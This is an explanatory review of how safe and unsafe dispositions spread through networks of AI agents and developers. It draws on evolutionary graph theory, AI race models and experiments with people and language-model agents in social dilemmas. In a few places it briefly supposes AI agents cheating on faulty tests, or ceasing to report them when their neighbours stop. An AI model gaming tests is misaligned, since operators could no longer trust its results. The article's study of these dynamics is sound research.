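The extreme suppressor is a network with a single source. One example is a chain in which each agent's copies replace only the agent to its right, so nothing replaces the leftmost agent. If the newcomer starts there, its type eventually fills the chain. If it starts anywhere else, copies from further left eventually wipe it out. Its chance of taking over is therefore 1/*N* whatever *r* is.

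| Network of 100 agents | Safe newcomer among unsafe agents | Unsafe newcomer among safe agents |
|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed, ring or grid | 0.03% | 5% |
| Star | 0.0004% | about 10% |
| Single source | 1% | 1% |

Lieberman and colleagues give the example of a company where ideas travel only downwards, so only the chief executive's ideas can prevail. A vendor that distributes a system prompt to its customers but never adopts theirs would be in a similar position, as would the developer of a base model from which many others are derived.

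With a single source, being safe no longer lowers a newcomer's chance of taking over the network. A safe newcomer's chance is 1%, about thirty times as high as in a well-mixed population, but this is just the chance that it starts at the source. Whoever controls the source decides which type eventually wins, though unsafe variants can be common downstream for a long time before then. If there are two sources, a type that starts at one of them never takes over the whole network, because it cannot replace the type at the other.

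Lieberman and colleagues also designed superstars, which link several of the star's bottlenecks in sequence. In a large enough superstar, even a tiny advantage makes a takeover almost certain. According to EvoLudo, their formula later proved far too optimistic for longer sequences. Near-perfect amplification is still possible, but it needs much larger networks than they thought. Takeovers on strong amplifiers also tend to be slow.

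### The update rule and the starting point

Under death–birth updating, where a random agent drops out and its neighbours compete for the empty place, the star becomes a suppressor. The agent that drops out is nearly always a leaf, whose only neighbour is the hub, so the hub's type fills the place without competition. Fitness matters only when the hub drops out and the leaves compete to replace it.

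Sharma, Das and colleagues (2025) derived formulas for this case in *Graph-structured populations elucidate the role of deleterious mutations in long-term evolution*. The table shows the results of these formulas for the unsafe newcomer among 99 safe agents, alongside an exact calculation for birth–death updating.

| Where the unsafe newcomer starts | Birth–death | Death–birth |
|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.1% | 51% |
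| A given leaf | 9.7% | 0.5% |
| Random position | 9.6% | 1.1% |

Under birth–death updating, the 99 leaves overwrite the hub so often that a newcomer there seldom lasts long enough to copy itself. Under death–birth updating, the hub is the best place for a newcomer to start, and the disadvantage of being safe barely matters there. A safe newcomer in the hub has a 49% chance of taking over, about 1,500 times its chance in a well-mixed population.

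For example, 99 teams of agents might share one prompt library. If successful teams keep replacing the library's prompt with their own, the process is close to birth–death, and a safe prompt placed in the library will probably soon be overwritten. If teams instead occasionally discard their own prompt and download the library's, the process is close to death–birth, and whoever writes the library's prompt has about an even chance of setting every team's prompt.

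The chance that a new type takes over a star also depends on how new types arise. A random starting position makes sense when any agent might try something new, and *Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors* gives the exploration of new behaviours or ideas as an example. If new types are instead copying errors, most of them appear in the hub under birth–death, because that is where most copies on a star land. *Construction of arbitrarily strong amplifiers of natural selection using evolutionary graph theory* notes that the fixation probability then tends to zero as the star grows. For the unsafe newcomer among 100 agents, it is about 0.2%, compared with 5% in a well-mixed population.

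In *Most undirected random graphs are amplifiers of selection for Birth-death dynamics*, Hindersin and Traulsen (2015) generated many small random networks with two-way links and computed the fixation probabilities numerically. Like the star, almost all were amplifiers under birth–death and suppressors under death–birth, and up to size 14 they found no amplifier under death–birth. Many of these effects may be weak, since most networks have fixation probabilities close to the well-mixed value. However, *Amplifiers of selection for the Moran process* (2024) describes an 11-agent network, called the fan, that amplifies advantages of 1% to 10% under death–birth but not under birth–death.

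Dew and Overton (2025), in *Understanding the rift between update rules in Evolutionary Graph Theory*, combined the two rules in a model where agents can die of natural causes as well as be replaced by a neighbour's offspring. With no natural deaths the model reproduces birth–death, and as natural deaths become more frequent it approaches death–birth. If ordinary agents have a birth rate of 1, the star suppresses selection for an advantageous newcomer in a large population once the natural death rate exceeds 1/√*N*, which is 0.1 for 100 agents and 0.01 for 10,000. A star-shaped copying graph would therefore probably suppress selection in a large fleet whose operators regularly retire agents for reasons unrelated to copying. *Transient amplifiers of selection and reducers of fixation for death-Birth updating* (2019) concludes that the update rule is part of the population structure and is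 "equal in importance to the graph itself".

### Hubs and cooperation

If an agent's payoff depends on its neighbours, hubs can also change how much it earns. Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco reported in 2005 that scale-free networks greatly help cooperation. In such models, each agent plays with all its neighbours and adds up the payoffs, so a hub can earn far more than any other agent, and its neighbours tend to copy it.

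In a donation game with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, a cooperating hub with 20 neighbours, half of them cooperators, earns 10 × 3 − 20 = 10. If a defector next to the hub has four neighbours, two of them cooperators, it earns 6 and will tend to switch to cooperation. As more neighbours switch, the hub's payoff rises towards 40. A defecting hub earns more at first, 30, but its neighbours copy it too. Once they all defect, it earns nothing, and a cooperator elsewhere in the network may then be able to convert it to cooperation. A hub's long-run success therefore depends on how well its strategy does against copies of itself, which favours cooperation.

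Later work found that the gain shrinks or vanishes when each agent's payoff is divided by its number of neighbours. In the example, the cooperating hub then scores 0.5 and the ordinary defector 1.5, so the defector has no reason to switch. For AI agents, the gain therefore depends on whether people rank them by a sum, such as total revenue or the number of tasks completed, or by an average, such as success rate. If operators copy the agents with the best success rates, hubs lose most of their influence.

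### A model of the AI development race

In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han and three colleagues applied the same kind of game theory to companies that build AI. The players are development teams racing to be first to a powerful AI system. A team with the safe disposition, called SAFE, pays for safety precautions at every step of development and moves at speed 1, while an UNSAFE team pays nothing and moves faster, at speed *s*.

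Two teams at a time race through *W* rounds of development. They earn money in two ways:

- In every round they share a benefit *b* from selling their current products, in proportion to their speeds. A SAFE team pays a cost *c*. An UNSAFE team risks exposure with probability *p*(found out), in which case its product earns nothing that round. A SAFE rival then collects all of *b*.
- The first to finish wins a prize *B*, which the two share if they finish together. An UNSAFE team loses everything, including its product income, with probability *p*(disaster).

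Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, took this model from the well-mixed population to networks. In one of their main settings, *W* = 100, *B* = 10,000, *b* = 4, *c* = 1, *s* = 1.5, and the risks of exposure and disaster are both 50%. The average payoffs per round are then:

| | Against SAFE | Against UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
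| SAFE team earns | 51 | 1.8 |
| UNSAFE team earns | 75.6 | 38.3 |

Two SAFE teams each get 50 per round from splitting the prize, plus 1 per round from products after paying for precautions. An UNSAFE team facing a SAFE one finishes in two thirds of the time and takes the whole prize, which is then worth 150 per round. It also makes 1.2 per round from products, but the risk of disaster halves its total. The SAFE team gets only its product income. Precautions cost only 1 per round, so nearly all of the cost of safety comes from losing the race.

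Like the donation game, this is a prisoner's dilemma, with SAFE in place of cooperation. The dilemma depends on the risk of disaster. When the prize is much larger than the other payoffs, two SAFE teams earn more than two UNSAFE ones if that risk is above 1 − 1/*s*, which is one third here. But against an equal mix of SAFE and UNSAFE rivals, SAFE earns more than UNSAFE only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or about 78%. Between these two values, imitation in a well-mixed population leads to unsafe development, even though every team would earn more if all were safe.

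In a very long race (*W* = 1,000,000), the dilemma can be reversed. The prize adds almost nothing per round, so payoffs depend almost entirely on product income. If the risk of exposure is 60% and the risk of disaster is 10%, a SAFE team earns more than an UNSAFE one against either kind of rival, because customers often abandon the UNSAFE team's products. Yet two UNSAFE teams would earn 1.16 each, compared with 1.0 for two SAFE teams. Under the model, risk-taking should therefore be encouraged in this case.

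That recommendation rests on a narrow view of what is good for society, because the payoffs include only the teams' own earnings. In the model, a disaster harms only the team that caused it, not the public or even a careful rival. If a disaster also hurt outsiders, safe development could be better for society at risk levels where unsafe development comes out better in the model, but the teams' payoffs, and so their behaviour, would stay the same.

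### The race on a network

Cimpeanu and colleagues compared a well-mixed population of 100 teams, a 32-by-32 grid in which each team has four neighbours, and two kinds of scale-free network with 1,000 teams and an average of four links per team. One of the scale-free kinds is also highly clustered.

Each team races against all its neighbours and adds up the payoffs. Then one randomly chosen team at a time compares itself with a random neighbour and copies that neighbour's strategy with a probability given by the Fermi rule with β = 1. Because the payoffs are so large, a SAFE team in the short race that compares itself with a neighbour earning 25 more is practically certain to copy it. Selection is therefore much stronger than the weak selection assumed in the *b*/*c* > *k* rule.

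Results on the grid were almost the same as in a well-mixed population, even with eight neighbours, so local interaction alone did little to make behaviour safer. In the short race, scale-free networks made unsafe behaviour markedly less common over much of the range of disaster risk where it is a dilemma, and the highly clustered networks had the least of it. Towards the low end of that range, however, hubs did not help enough, and Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that regulation would still be needed.

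In the long race, scale-free networks made unsafe behaviour more common. This happened mostly where two UNSAFE teams earn more than two SAFE ones, but sometimes where they earn less. So hubs tend to promote whichever strategy earns more when everyone uses it, whether or not that strategy is safe. They do this because a hub's neighbours become like the hub, which is also why hubs promote cooperation in the donation game.

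The whole effect depends on adding up each team's payoffs from all its rivals. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided that total by the team's number of rivals, the scale-free networks behaved much like the grid. Dividing removes the advantage that a SAFE hub gets from having many rivals. By the payoff table, a SAFE hub with 40 SAFE rivals earns 2,040 per round in total, far more than the 302 earned by an UNSAFE team with four SAFE rivals. But the hub earns only 51 per rival, compared with 75.6 for the UNSAFE team.

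### Can a few hubs make the whole network safe?

Cimpeanu and colleagues then turned some teams into "zealots", which stayed SAFE whatever they earned, starting with the best-connected. In the short race with a 50% risk of disaster, safety rose sharply across the network as they converted the hubs. Converting teams with fewer links added less, and the effect soon levelled off. When they converted the same top 10% of teams in reverse order, leaving the largest hubs until last, they did not see the same sharp rise. In a well-mixed population, turning 10% of teams into zealots hardly affected the others.

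In the long race, making only the largest hub permanently SAFE, one team in 1,000, was enough in most runs to turn the whole population SAFE. But being SAFE involves no sacrifice in this race, because with the payoffs Cimpeanu and colleagues used, a SAFE team earns more per rival than an UNSAFE one, whoever the rival is. Unsafe behaviour can still persist because hubs collect payoffs from so many rivals. With a 30% risk of disaster, an UNSAFE hub with 40 UNSAFE rivals earns about 36 per round, while a SAFE team with four UNSAFE rivals earns about 8. Making the hub SAFE removes the main reason unsafe behaviour persists.

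The short race is the better test of a disposition that actually disadvantages its holder, and the evidence there is more mixed. Cimpeanu and colleagues argue that a small minority of influential developers can drastically reduce the tensions of the race in almost all cases. But in supplementary simulations, they converted 10% of the high-degree teams and raised those teams' payoffs by 10 million so that neighbours would always want to copy them. This helped only slightly, and they acknowledge that targeting a very small minority does not remove the problem entirely.

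Relying on hubs also carries a risk. In the long race with a 10% risk of disaster, a permanently SAFE hub pushed the population away from the strategy that would have earned everyone more. That is a mistake by the model's standard, and to avoid it a regulator would have to know what kind of race it was dealing with.

### What the race model assumes about firms

Every team's strategy in the model is either to always take precautions or to never take them. None can promise to be careful as long as its rivals are, or slow down as the danger grows. Cimpeanu and colleagues expect that adding such conditional strategies would change little in the short race but could matter in the long one, at least when all teams have similar numbers of links.

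The model also uses one network for both competition and copying. A team sees how much its direct rivals earn and copies its safety policy only from them. Real firms might copy a successful company in another market or follow an industry standard, and they may not know what precautions a rival takes. In the donation game under weak selection, cooperation does worse when the two networks differ. It is an open question whether the same is true of the race, but the benefit of hubs depends on a team's rivals being the ones that copy it.

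Adding up payoffs implies that a firm with 40 rivals can win 40 separate prizes. This assumption makes sense for firms that compete in many markets, and Cimpeanu and colleagues point out that firms differ widely in how many they enter. It fits a single race to build the most powerful AI less well. If a handful of firms all compete with one another for one prize, the network has no hubs, and the well-mixed results are probably the better guide.

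Permanently SAFE hubs are also an idealisation, because they stay in business and keep all their links however much they lose. In a short race, a SAFE hub surrounded by UNSAFE rivals would earn 1.8 per rival, while each rival made 38 or more from its other races. A real company in that position might lose its investors or customers, and therefore its influence, unless a regulator held its rivals to the same standard.

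### Which AI systems a network adopts

Fernandes, Santos and Lopes (2020), in *Adoption Dynamics and Societal Impact of AI Systems in Complex Networks*, moved from the firms that build AI to the people who use it. In their simulation, each of 1,000 individuals either makes their own decisions or hands them to an AI system. Half start without AI, and the other half are divided equally among four kinds of system:

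- Selfish systems maximise their user's gain when dealing with a human.
- Utilitarian systems maximise the combined gain of both parties.
- Human-conscious systems look for gains for their user, but try to leave the humans they deal with no worse off on average.
- Nash systems look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices in which neither party could gain by changing only its own.

The disposition here is whose interests a system serves. The user of a utilitarian system gives up gains to benefit the other party, and only another utilitarian system does the same in return.

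Individuals interact with their neighbours on a scale-free network and add up the payoffs. Humans see the value of each choice with noise, whereas AI systems see the true values and can predict what a human will do. Individuals copy better-performing neighbours under the Fermi rule, with β = 0.1. A human can adopt an AI system only if their total payoff is at least 1, which represents the cost of adoption.

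With fixed links, about 70% of the population ended up without AI and about 30% with selfish systems. The other three kinds of system disappeared. Users of selfish systems averaged a payoff of 5.0. People without AI averaged −0.3, which left most of them too poor to adopt a system. The average over everyone was 1.24, below the 1.39 of a population with no AI. If everyone had used a utilitarian system, the average would have been 3.05.

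Fernandes and colleagues had found much the same outcome in an earlier model without a network, so here the hubs did not help the costly disposition spread. When the cost of adoption was removed, everyone adopted AI, but about 77% of it was selfish, and the average payoff was 1.38, practically the same as with no AI.

Utilitarian systems survived only when individuals could also replace a neighbour with someone chosen at random, and had about 99 chances to do so for every chance to copy. Each of the four kinds of system then ended up with roughly a quarter of the population, but utilitarian users averaged 14 links and everyone else averaged fewer than one. The utilitarian users had cut off the others and interacted almost entirely with each other, with an average payoff above 10. When individuals also dropped links that merely brought no extra gain, everyone outside the utilitarian group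 ended up with no links. Selfish systems remained about as common as utilitarian ones because their isolated users had nobody left to copy.

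## People and language models playing on fixed and changing networks

Most of the results so far assume that agents see what others earn and tend to copy those who earn more. Hubs, for example, spread their strategies mainly because they earn so much. Experiments can test whether people or language models really copy this way, and several research groups have placed both on networks like those in the theory.

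### 1,229 students on two networks

*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment with 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 from 42 schools in Aragón, Spain. Of these, 625 played on a 25-by-25 grid, where each had four neighbours, and the other 604 played on a network with hubs, where players had 2 to 16 neighbours. In each round a player either cooperated with all neighbours or defected against all of them. Two cooperators earned 7 each, and two defectors earned nothing. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator earned nothing. A player with three cooperating neighbours therefore earned 21 from them by cooperating and 30 by defecting.

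The students kept the same neighbours for 51 rounds, without knowing when the game would end. After each round they saw what each neighbour had chosen and earned. They then played another 59 rounds in which the software shuffled their neighbours every time.

Cooperation fell almost identically on the two networks, quickly from about 60% to about 40% and then gradually to about 30%. Simulations of players who imitate high earners had predicted high cooperation with these payoffs, especially on the network with hubs. When neighbours were shuffled, cooperation was low from the start. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues concluded that, among people, the network of contacts does not seem to influence the overall outcome.

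The comparison between the two networks is stronger evidence for this conclusion than the comparison with shuffled neighbours. All the students played the fixed rounds first, so they may have learned to defect before the shuffling began.

### Responding to behaviour instead of earnings

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues also examined how individual students decided. A few cooperated in more than 70% of rounds, and a sizeable group in fewer than 20%. Most were in between, and their choices depended on their own and their neighbours' last moves. Students who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many of their neighbours had cooperated too. Students who had just defected were less likely to cooperate, and having cooperative neighbours did not encourage them to, but if anything led them to take advantage.

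Researchers call this pattern moody conditional cooperation. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, had already found it on a smaller grid with the same payoffs. The students could see how much more their defecting neighbours earned than their cooperating ones, but the size of that gap had no detectable effect on their next move.

If people follow this rule, the shape of the network should hardly matter. A student with two cooperators among four neighbours sees the same share of cooperation as a hub with eight among sixteen, and responds similarly. Clusters of cooperators cannot grow by earning more than the defectors around them, because nobody copies the high earners. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) had predicted the result with a model that used the observed rule and produced the same level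 of cooperation on very different networks as in a well-mixed population.

That model did not predict the slow decline in cooperation. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues suspect that some conditional cooperators gave up and became permanent defectors. A later model, in *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016), describes the same students as weighing selfishness against conformity.

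The hub result is less surprising given how the software displayed earnings to the students. A hub with 8 cooperators among its 16 neighbours earned 56 by cooperating, but the software rescaled each neighbour's earnings to the viewer's number of neighbours, so a student with four neighbours saw 14. In simulations, hubs lose most of their influence when modellers divide payoffs by the number of neighbours, so even students who copied high earners might have shown no hub effect. The rescaling does not explain the low cooperation on the grid, where everyone had four neighbours.

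Other experiments had also found little benefit from fixed networks. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, put groups of 24 people on five networks, ranging from separate cliques to a random network, and found that how much people contributed did not differ significantly between networks. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, analysed 400 players on fixed and changing grids. This was one of several experiments in which players cooperated far less than models had predicted.

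### Stable cooperation on a ring

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) proposed, more simply, that most of these failures occurred because the benefit of cooperating was too small for the number of neighbours. In Suri and Watts's experiment, for instance, the effective benefit-to-cost ratio was 2.67 and each player had five neighbours, so *b*/*c* > *k* did not hold.

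To test the condition directly, they arranged people in a ring and linked each to the nearest two, four or six others. A player who cooperated lost 10 points per neighbour, and each neighbour gained 20, 40 or 60 points. Players saw their neighbours' choices and earnings after each round.

In the first experiment, 109 Yale students played 50 rounds in groups of about eight, with *b*/*c* = 6 and two neighbours each. Cooperation remained high when they kept their places on the ring and declined when the experimenters shuffled them every round. In the second experiment, 1,163 people recruited online played 15 rounds in groups of about 24, covering all nine combinations of benefit and number of neighbours. Cooperation levelled off in the second half of the game where *b*/*c* was greater than *k*, but kept falling where *b*/*c* was equal to *k* or lower.

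Cooperators also formed clusters only where *b*/*c* exceeded *k*. Under those conditions, defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. Shuffling the players made cooperation decline even when the ratio was high enough, so high payoffs alone don't explain the result. The results also match the theory after correcting for the small groups. The exact formula for finite populations requires a ratio above 5.5 for a ring of 24 players with four neighbours each, and the one successful combination with four neighbours had a ratio of 6.

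The results from the students in Aragón are harder to explain this way. Under a generalised version of the condition, their game had an effective ratio of 5.67, which is above both the four neighbours each student had on the grid and the average of 3.13 neighbours on the network with hubs. Rand and colleagues reply that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran each network only once, and that school students may have experimented more with their choices.

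When players experiment, one unexpected defection can break up a cluster of cooperators. In the ring experiment, cooperators with only cooperating neighbours switched to defection 5.1% of the time when *b*/*c* exceeded *k*, and 14.1% of the time otherwise. Rand and colleagues calculate that a 5.1% rate raises the required *b*/*c* ratio for four neighbours from 4 to 4.99. A somewhat higher rate could therefore have made cooperation fail on the students' grid, but this is a conjecture.

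More recent work suggests that hubs can influence people without anyone copying their strategy. *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness* reports experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The experimenters first identified responders who cared strongly about fairness. When these people occupied the hubs, offers across the network became fairer. A responder at a hub can put pressure on many proposers at once by rejecting low offers.

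### When players can choose their partners

In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011), players could also break links and form new ones. About 800 volunteers took part, according to The Harvard Crimson (2011). The ratio of benefit to cost was 2, below the average of 3.25 neighbours per player, so the condition for cooperation on fixed networks was not met. As expected, cooperation failed on fixed networks. It also failed when players could change their links only occasionally, but remained high when they could change them often.

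Players tended to drop defectors and link to cooperators, so a player who defected gave up nothing to help others but lost partners and their help. Under these conditions, cooperating can benefit a player even if nobody copies anybody. The utilitarian AI systems in Fernandes and colleagues' simulations survived in a similar way, by cutting off everyone else.

Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013), in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, found that when links could change, selfishness was still contagious but people otherwise responded less to what their neighbours did. Jordan and colleagues suggest that a player surrounded by defectors may still cooperate to attract better partners.

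| | Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2012 | Rand and colleagues, 2014 | Rand and colleagues, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players per network | 625 and 604 | about 8 or 24 | up to 20 |
| Neighbours per player | 4, or 2 to 16 | 2, 4 or 6 | 3.25 on average |
| Effective *b*/*c* | 5.67 | 2, 4 or 6 | 2 |
| Players see neighbours' earnings | yes, rescaled | yes | no |
| Cooperation on fixed links | declines | stable if *b*/*c* > *k* | declines |
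| Cooperation if players often change links | untested | untested | stays high |

Partner choice protects a disposition only if partners notice its benefits and care about them. Teammates therefore have no reason to drop an agent that cheats on a faulty test, unless the cheating also harms them or someone has told them to avoid agents that cheat.

### Language models in the students' places

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated the Aragón experiment with language models, using the same two networks, payoffs and sequence of shuffled neighbours. Before each round, each agent received its own and its neighbours' last choices and rescaled earnings. Agents were told to maximise their own earnings. The experimenters called the two choices green and brown to make it less likely that a model would recognise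 the prisoner's dilemma.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues first ran nine open-weight models on the grid, one at a time, and cooperation varied widely. Qwen3 32B cooperated the most. Two Llama models also behaved differently from their variants with altered alignment training. Llama 4 behaved most like the students overall, so the researchers used it for the remaining tests. The table shows the average share of rounds in which a player cooperated, with the standard deviation between players in brackets.

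| Network | Students | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Fixed network with hubs | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Grid, shuffled | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Network with hubs, shuffled | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

On the fixed networks, Llama 4 reproduced the students' early decline in cooperation, and hubs again made little difference. But Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues had picked Llama 4 because it matched the students on the grid, so that match is weak evidence that it behaves like people. When neighbours were shuffled, the agents cooperated 12 percentage points more on the network with hubs than on the grid, compared with 3 points for the students.

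The individual agents were less like people. On the grid, their cooperation rates varied less than half as much as the students', as might be expected from hundreds of copies of one model. They responded to how many neighbours had cooperated, but often more strongly than people did. After a defection on the grid, this response ran in the opposite direction to the students'. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random brought some results closer to the human ones, but the agents' decision rule still didn't match.

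The prompt also told the agents that their neighbours were human, and Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues say this affected behaviour substantially. Agents that know their neighbours are also agents may therefore act differently.

### Shortcuts, hubs and rewiring among language models

*NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) studied 50 agents running on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, and prompted to have different Myers–Briggs personality types. Unlike the students, an agent could cooperate with one neighbour and defect against another. In a regular lattice where every agent had four neighbours, both sides cooperated on 47.8% of links, averaged over 20 rounds. In small-world networks, where random shortcuts replace some of the local links, the figure was 45.6% with a rewiring probability of 0.1 and 36.7% with a probability of 0.5. Qiu argues that the lattice protects clusters of cooperators, while shortcuts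 let defectors reach them.

The network measurements don't fit this explanation well. A ring lattice with four neighbours per agent has a clustering of 50%, but Qiu reports only 9% for the regular network, compared with 34% and 14% for the two small-world networks. The regular network had the most cooperation but the least clustering, so protected clusters are unlikely to be the reason. Cooperation was lower in the small-world network with more shortcuts, but with 300 agents that difference almost disappeared, at 49.8% against 49.5%. The results also depended on chance, since changing the random seed moved the regular network's result from 48% to as much as 65%.

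The personalities of the hubs made a larger difference. On a scale-free network, mutual cooperation averaged 67.5% when Qiu gave the five best-connected agents a considerate personality, 28% when they had a commanding, goal-driven one, and 43.8% when personalities were random. Some of this difference comes directly from the hubs' own behaviour, since they play in many of the games.

Qiu also tested removing parts of the prompt. Cooperation fell from about 45% to about 25% without the sentence about how many neighbours had cooperated in the last round. Removing the history of play with a partner made hardly any difference. These agents responded more to their neighbours' overall behaviour than to how a particular partner had treated them. They could not have imitated high earners, because the prompt did not include neighbours' earnings.

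*Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which language models could choose their partners. In each of 16 rounds, an agent could pay 5 cents per neighbour to give each neighbour 10 cents. Agents then had chances to drop or add links. In groups that mixed four models, Mistral cooperated at least 94% of the time, while Phi-3 never cooperated more than 37% of the time. Overall cooperation was 66% in groups that started from a small-world network and 76% in groups that started from a random one.

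But each group had only eight agents, so "small-world" means little here. Agents in that network started with an average of 6.25 of 7 possible links, compared with 2.5 in the random network, so the difference in cooperation may be due to the number of neighbours rather than how the links were arranged. Fardnia and colleagues also had no fixed network for comparison, so their experiment can't show whether changing partners increased cooperation. Groups of cooperative models did gain links, while groups of Gemma 3, which cooperated less, lost them, as one would expect if models, like people, prefer cooperative partners.

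In Fardnia and colleagues' experiments, the wording of the prompt affected cooperation at least as much as the starting network did. Cooperation averaged 65% with neutral instructions, 89% when agents were told to maximise their own wealth, and 93% when they were told to maximise society's wealth.

### Which copying rule the evidence supports

For people playing a social dilemma, the evidence favours conditional cooperation over imitation of high earners. The main evidence for imitation is the ring experiment, in which cooperation survived under the conditions predicted by a theory based on imitation. But Rand and colleagues point out that other rules could produce the same threshold. With four neighbours and a benefit of 60 points, a cooperator gives up 40 points and more than recovers them from a single cooperating neighbour. With a benefit of 40, the cooperator only breaks even. People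 who cooperate as long as they come out ahead would therefore also need *b*/*c* > *k*, even if they copied no one. This rule does not explain why most of the Aragón students stopped cooperating, since cooperating could never lose them points.

*Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* simulates another possibility, that players repeat what has worked for them. As in the human experiments, simulated players with two neighbours each cooperate more on a fixed network than on a shuffled one when *b*/*c* = 6, but not when *b*/*c* = 2. The review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* concludes that whether networks support or inhibit cooperation depends on how individuals update their strategies.

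People do seem to copy successful neighbours when there is no dilemma. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) compared people with agents running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a search game. Sixteen players look for the highest point on a hidden landscape, and each sees the past guesses and scores of three neighbours. People guessed close to a neighbour's previous position 54% of the time, and those who did so more often tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.69). The agents guessed close to a neighbour's position 77% of the time, but how often they did so had a correlation of only 0.25 with their scores.

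Some of the agents' apparent copying may be coincidence, because nearly all of them made their first guess at the exact centre of the map. When He and colleagues told them to start at random, copying rose to 86% and the correlation to 0.42. That one-sentence instruction raised average scores by 9.4 points, while the choice among eight networks changed them by less than 3. The correlations are also indirect evidence, since they don't show which neighbour an agent followed.

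Language models therefore seem to respond strongly to what their neighbours do, and there is little evidence that they consistently copy whoever earns most. Their behaviour varies too much with the model and the prompt for a single rule to describe them all.

This makes the prospects for safe acts that help only outsiders less certain than the payoff models suggest. Agents that respond mainly to how common a behaviour is could keep reporting faulty tests even though it lowers their scores, or they could stop soon after some of their neighbours do. But if an operator copies the prompts of the highest scorers, scores determine what spreads, even if the agents ignore them.

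## Language-model agents selected by their payoffs

In several experiments, language-model agents play a game, and then the experimenters or simulated users keep, copy or discard them according to their payoffs.

### A donor game over ten generations

In an early example, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents play a donation game. Each agent started with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, the software paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair, the donor, chose what share of its units to give up, and the other received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, so a recipient could not repay its donor. But donors could see how much the recipient had given when it was last a donor, and how much its partner in that round had given before that.

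The six richest agents then survived into the next generation. Six newcomers read the survivors' strategies and scores, and each wrote its own strategy. Each run lasted ten generations and used a single model, and each model had five runs.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, donations and average wealth rose over the generations. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable rise, and with GPT-4o average wealth fell in all five runs. Cooperation rose sharply in only three of the five Claude runs. The first generation in those three gave away 50% to 54% of its units on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation needs a minimum level of initial generosity, though five runs are too few to confirm this.

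Giving always leaves the donor poorer, so generous agents can survive only if later donors reward them. One Claude strategy from the tenth generation gave less to recipients who had donated under 24% on their last turn. A GPT-4o strategy from the same generation started by donating 6% and never gave more than 42%. When Vallinder and Hughes hid everything except the recipient's last donation, cooperation rose less with Claude.

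In another version, donors could also spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's units. Claude agents became even richer, although they punished in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer. The option made little difference to GPT-4o agents.

Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate the effect of selection from a bias in how models rewrite strategies. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If Claude tends to make any strategy more generous when it rewrites it, donations would rise even if the survivors were picked at random. To separate the two effects, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* added a version with random survival.

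### Simulated users who copy better-earning users

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, moved from a dozen agents to hundreds, and from pairs to larger groups. They asked three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to write strategies for three games. In half the prompts they asked for a "Collective" strategy, using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and in the other half for a "Selfish" one, using words such as "opportunistic". The model described each strategy in plain language and then turned it into a program. They generated 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game, for a total of 9,216 programs.

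Each game lasts 20 rounds. Players have two possible actions and learn only how many players cooperated in the previous round.

- In the public goods game, a player keeps one unit or contributes it. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among everyone, including those who gave nothing.
- In the collective risk game, a player again keeps or contributes one unit. If at least half the group contributes, a disaster is averted and everyone receives 2.
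- In the common pool game, players harvest a resource that regrows, such as a forest. A player can harvest with restraint or take twice as much. The stock renews itself fully if everyone shows restraint, but it disappears for good if everyone takes the larger amount in the first round.

The simulation has 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In every generation, they play in randomly formed groups, and then each user compares payoffs with one other user picked at random from the whole population. The user copies that peer's model and attitude under the Fermi rule, with β = 1 and payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the peer earned 0.1 more, the chance of copying is 52.5%, so any single comparison is only slightly biased towards success. A user who switches receives a new program, drawn from those that the chosen model wrote under the chosen attitude, rather than copying the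 peer's program. Users also occasionally change model or attitude at random.

Willis and colleagues ran this 100 times for each game and group size, with 2,000 generations in each run. The table gives averages over the last 100 generations. Welfare is the group's total payoff, on a scale from the lowest total the game allows (0%) to the highest (100%).

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
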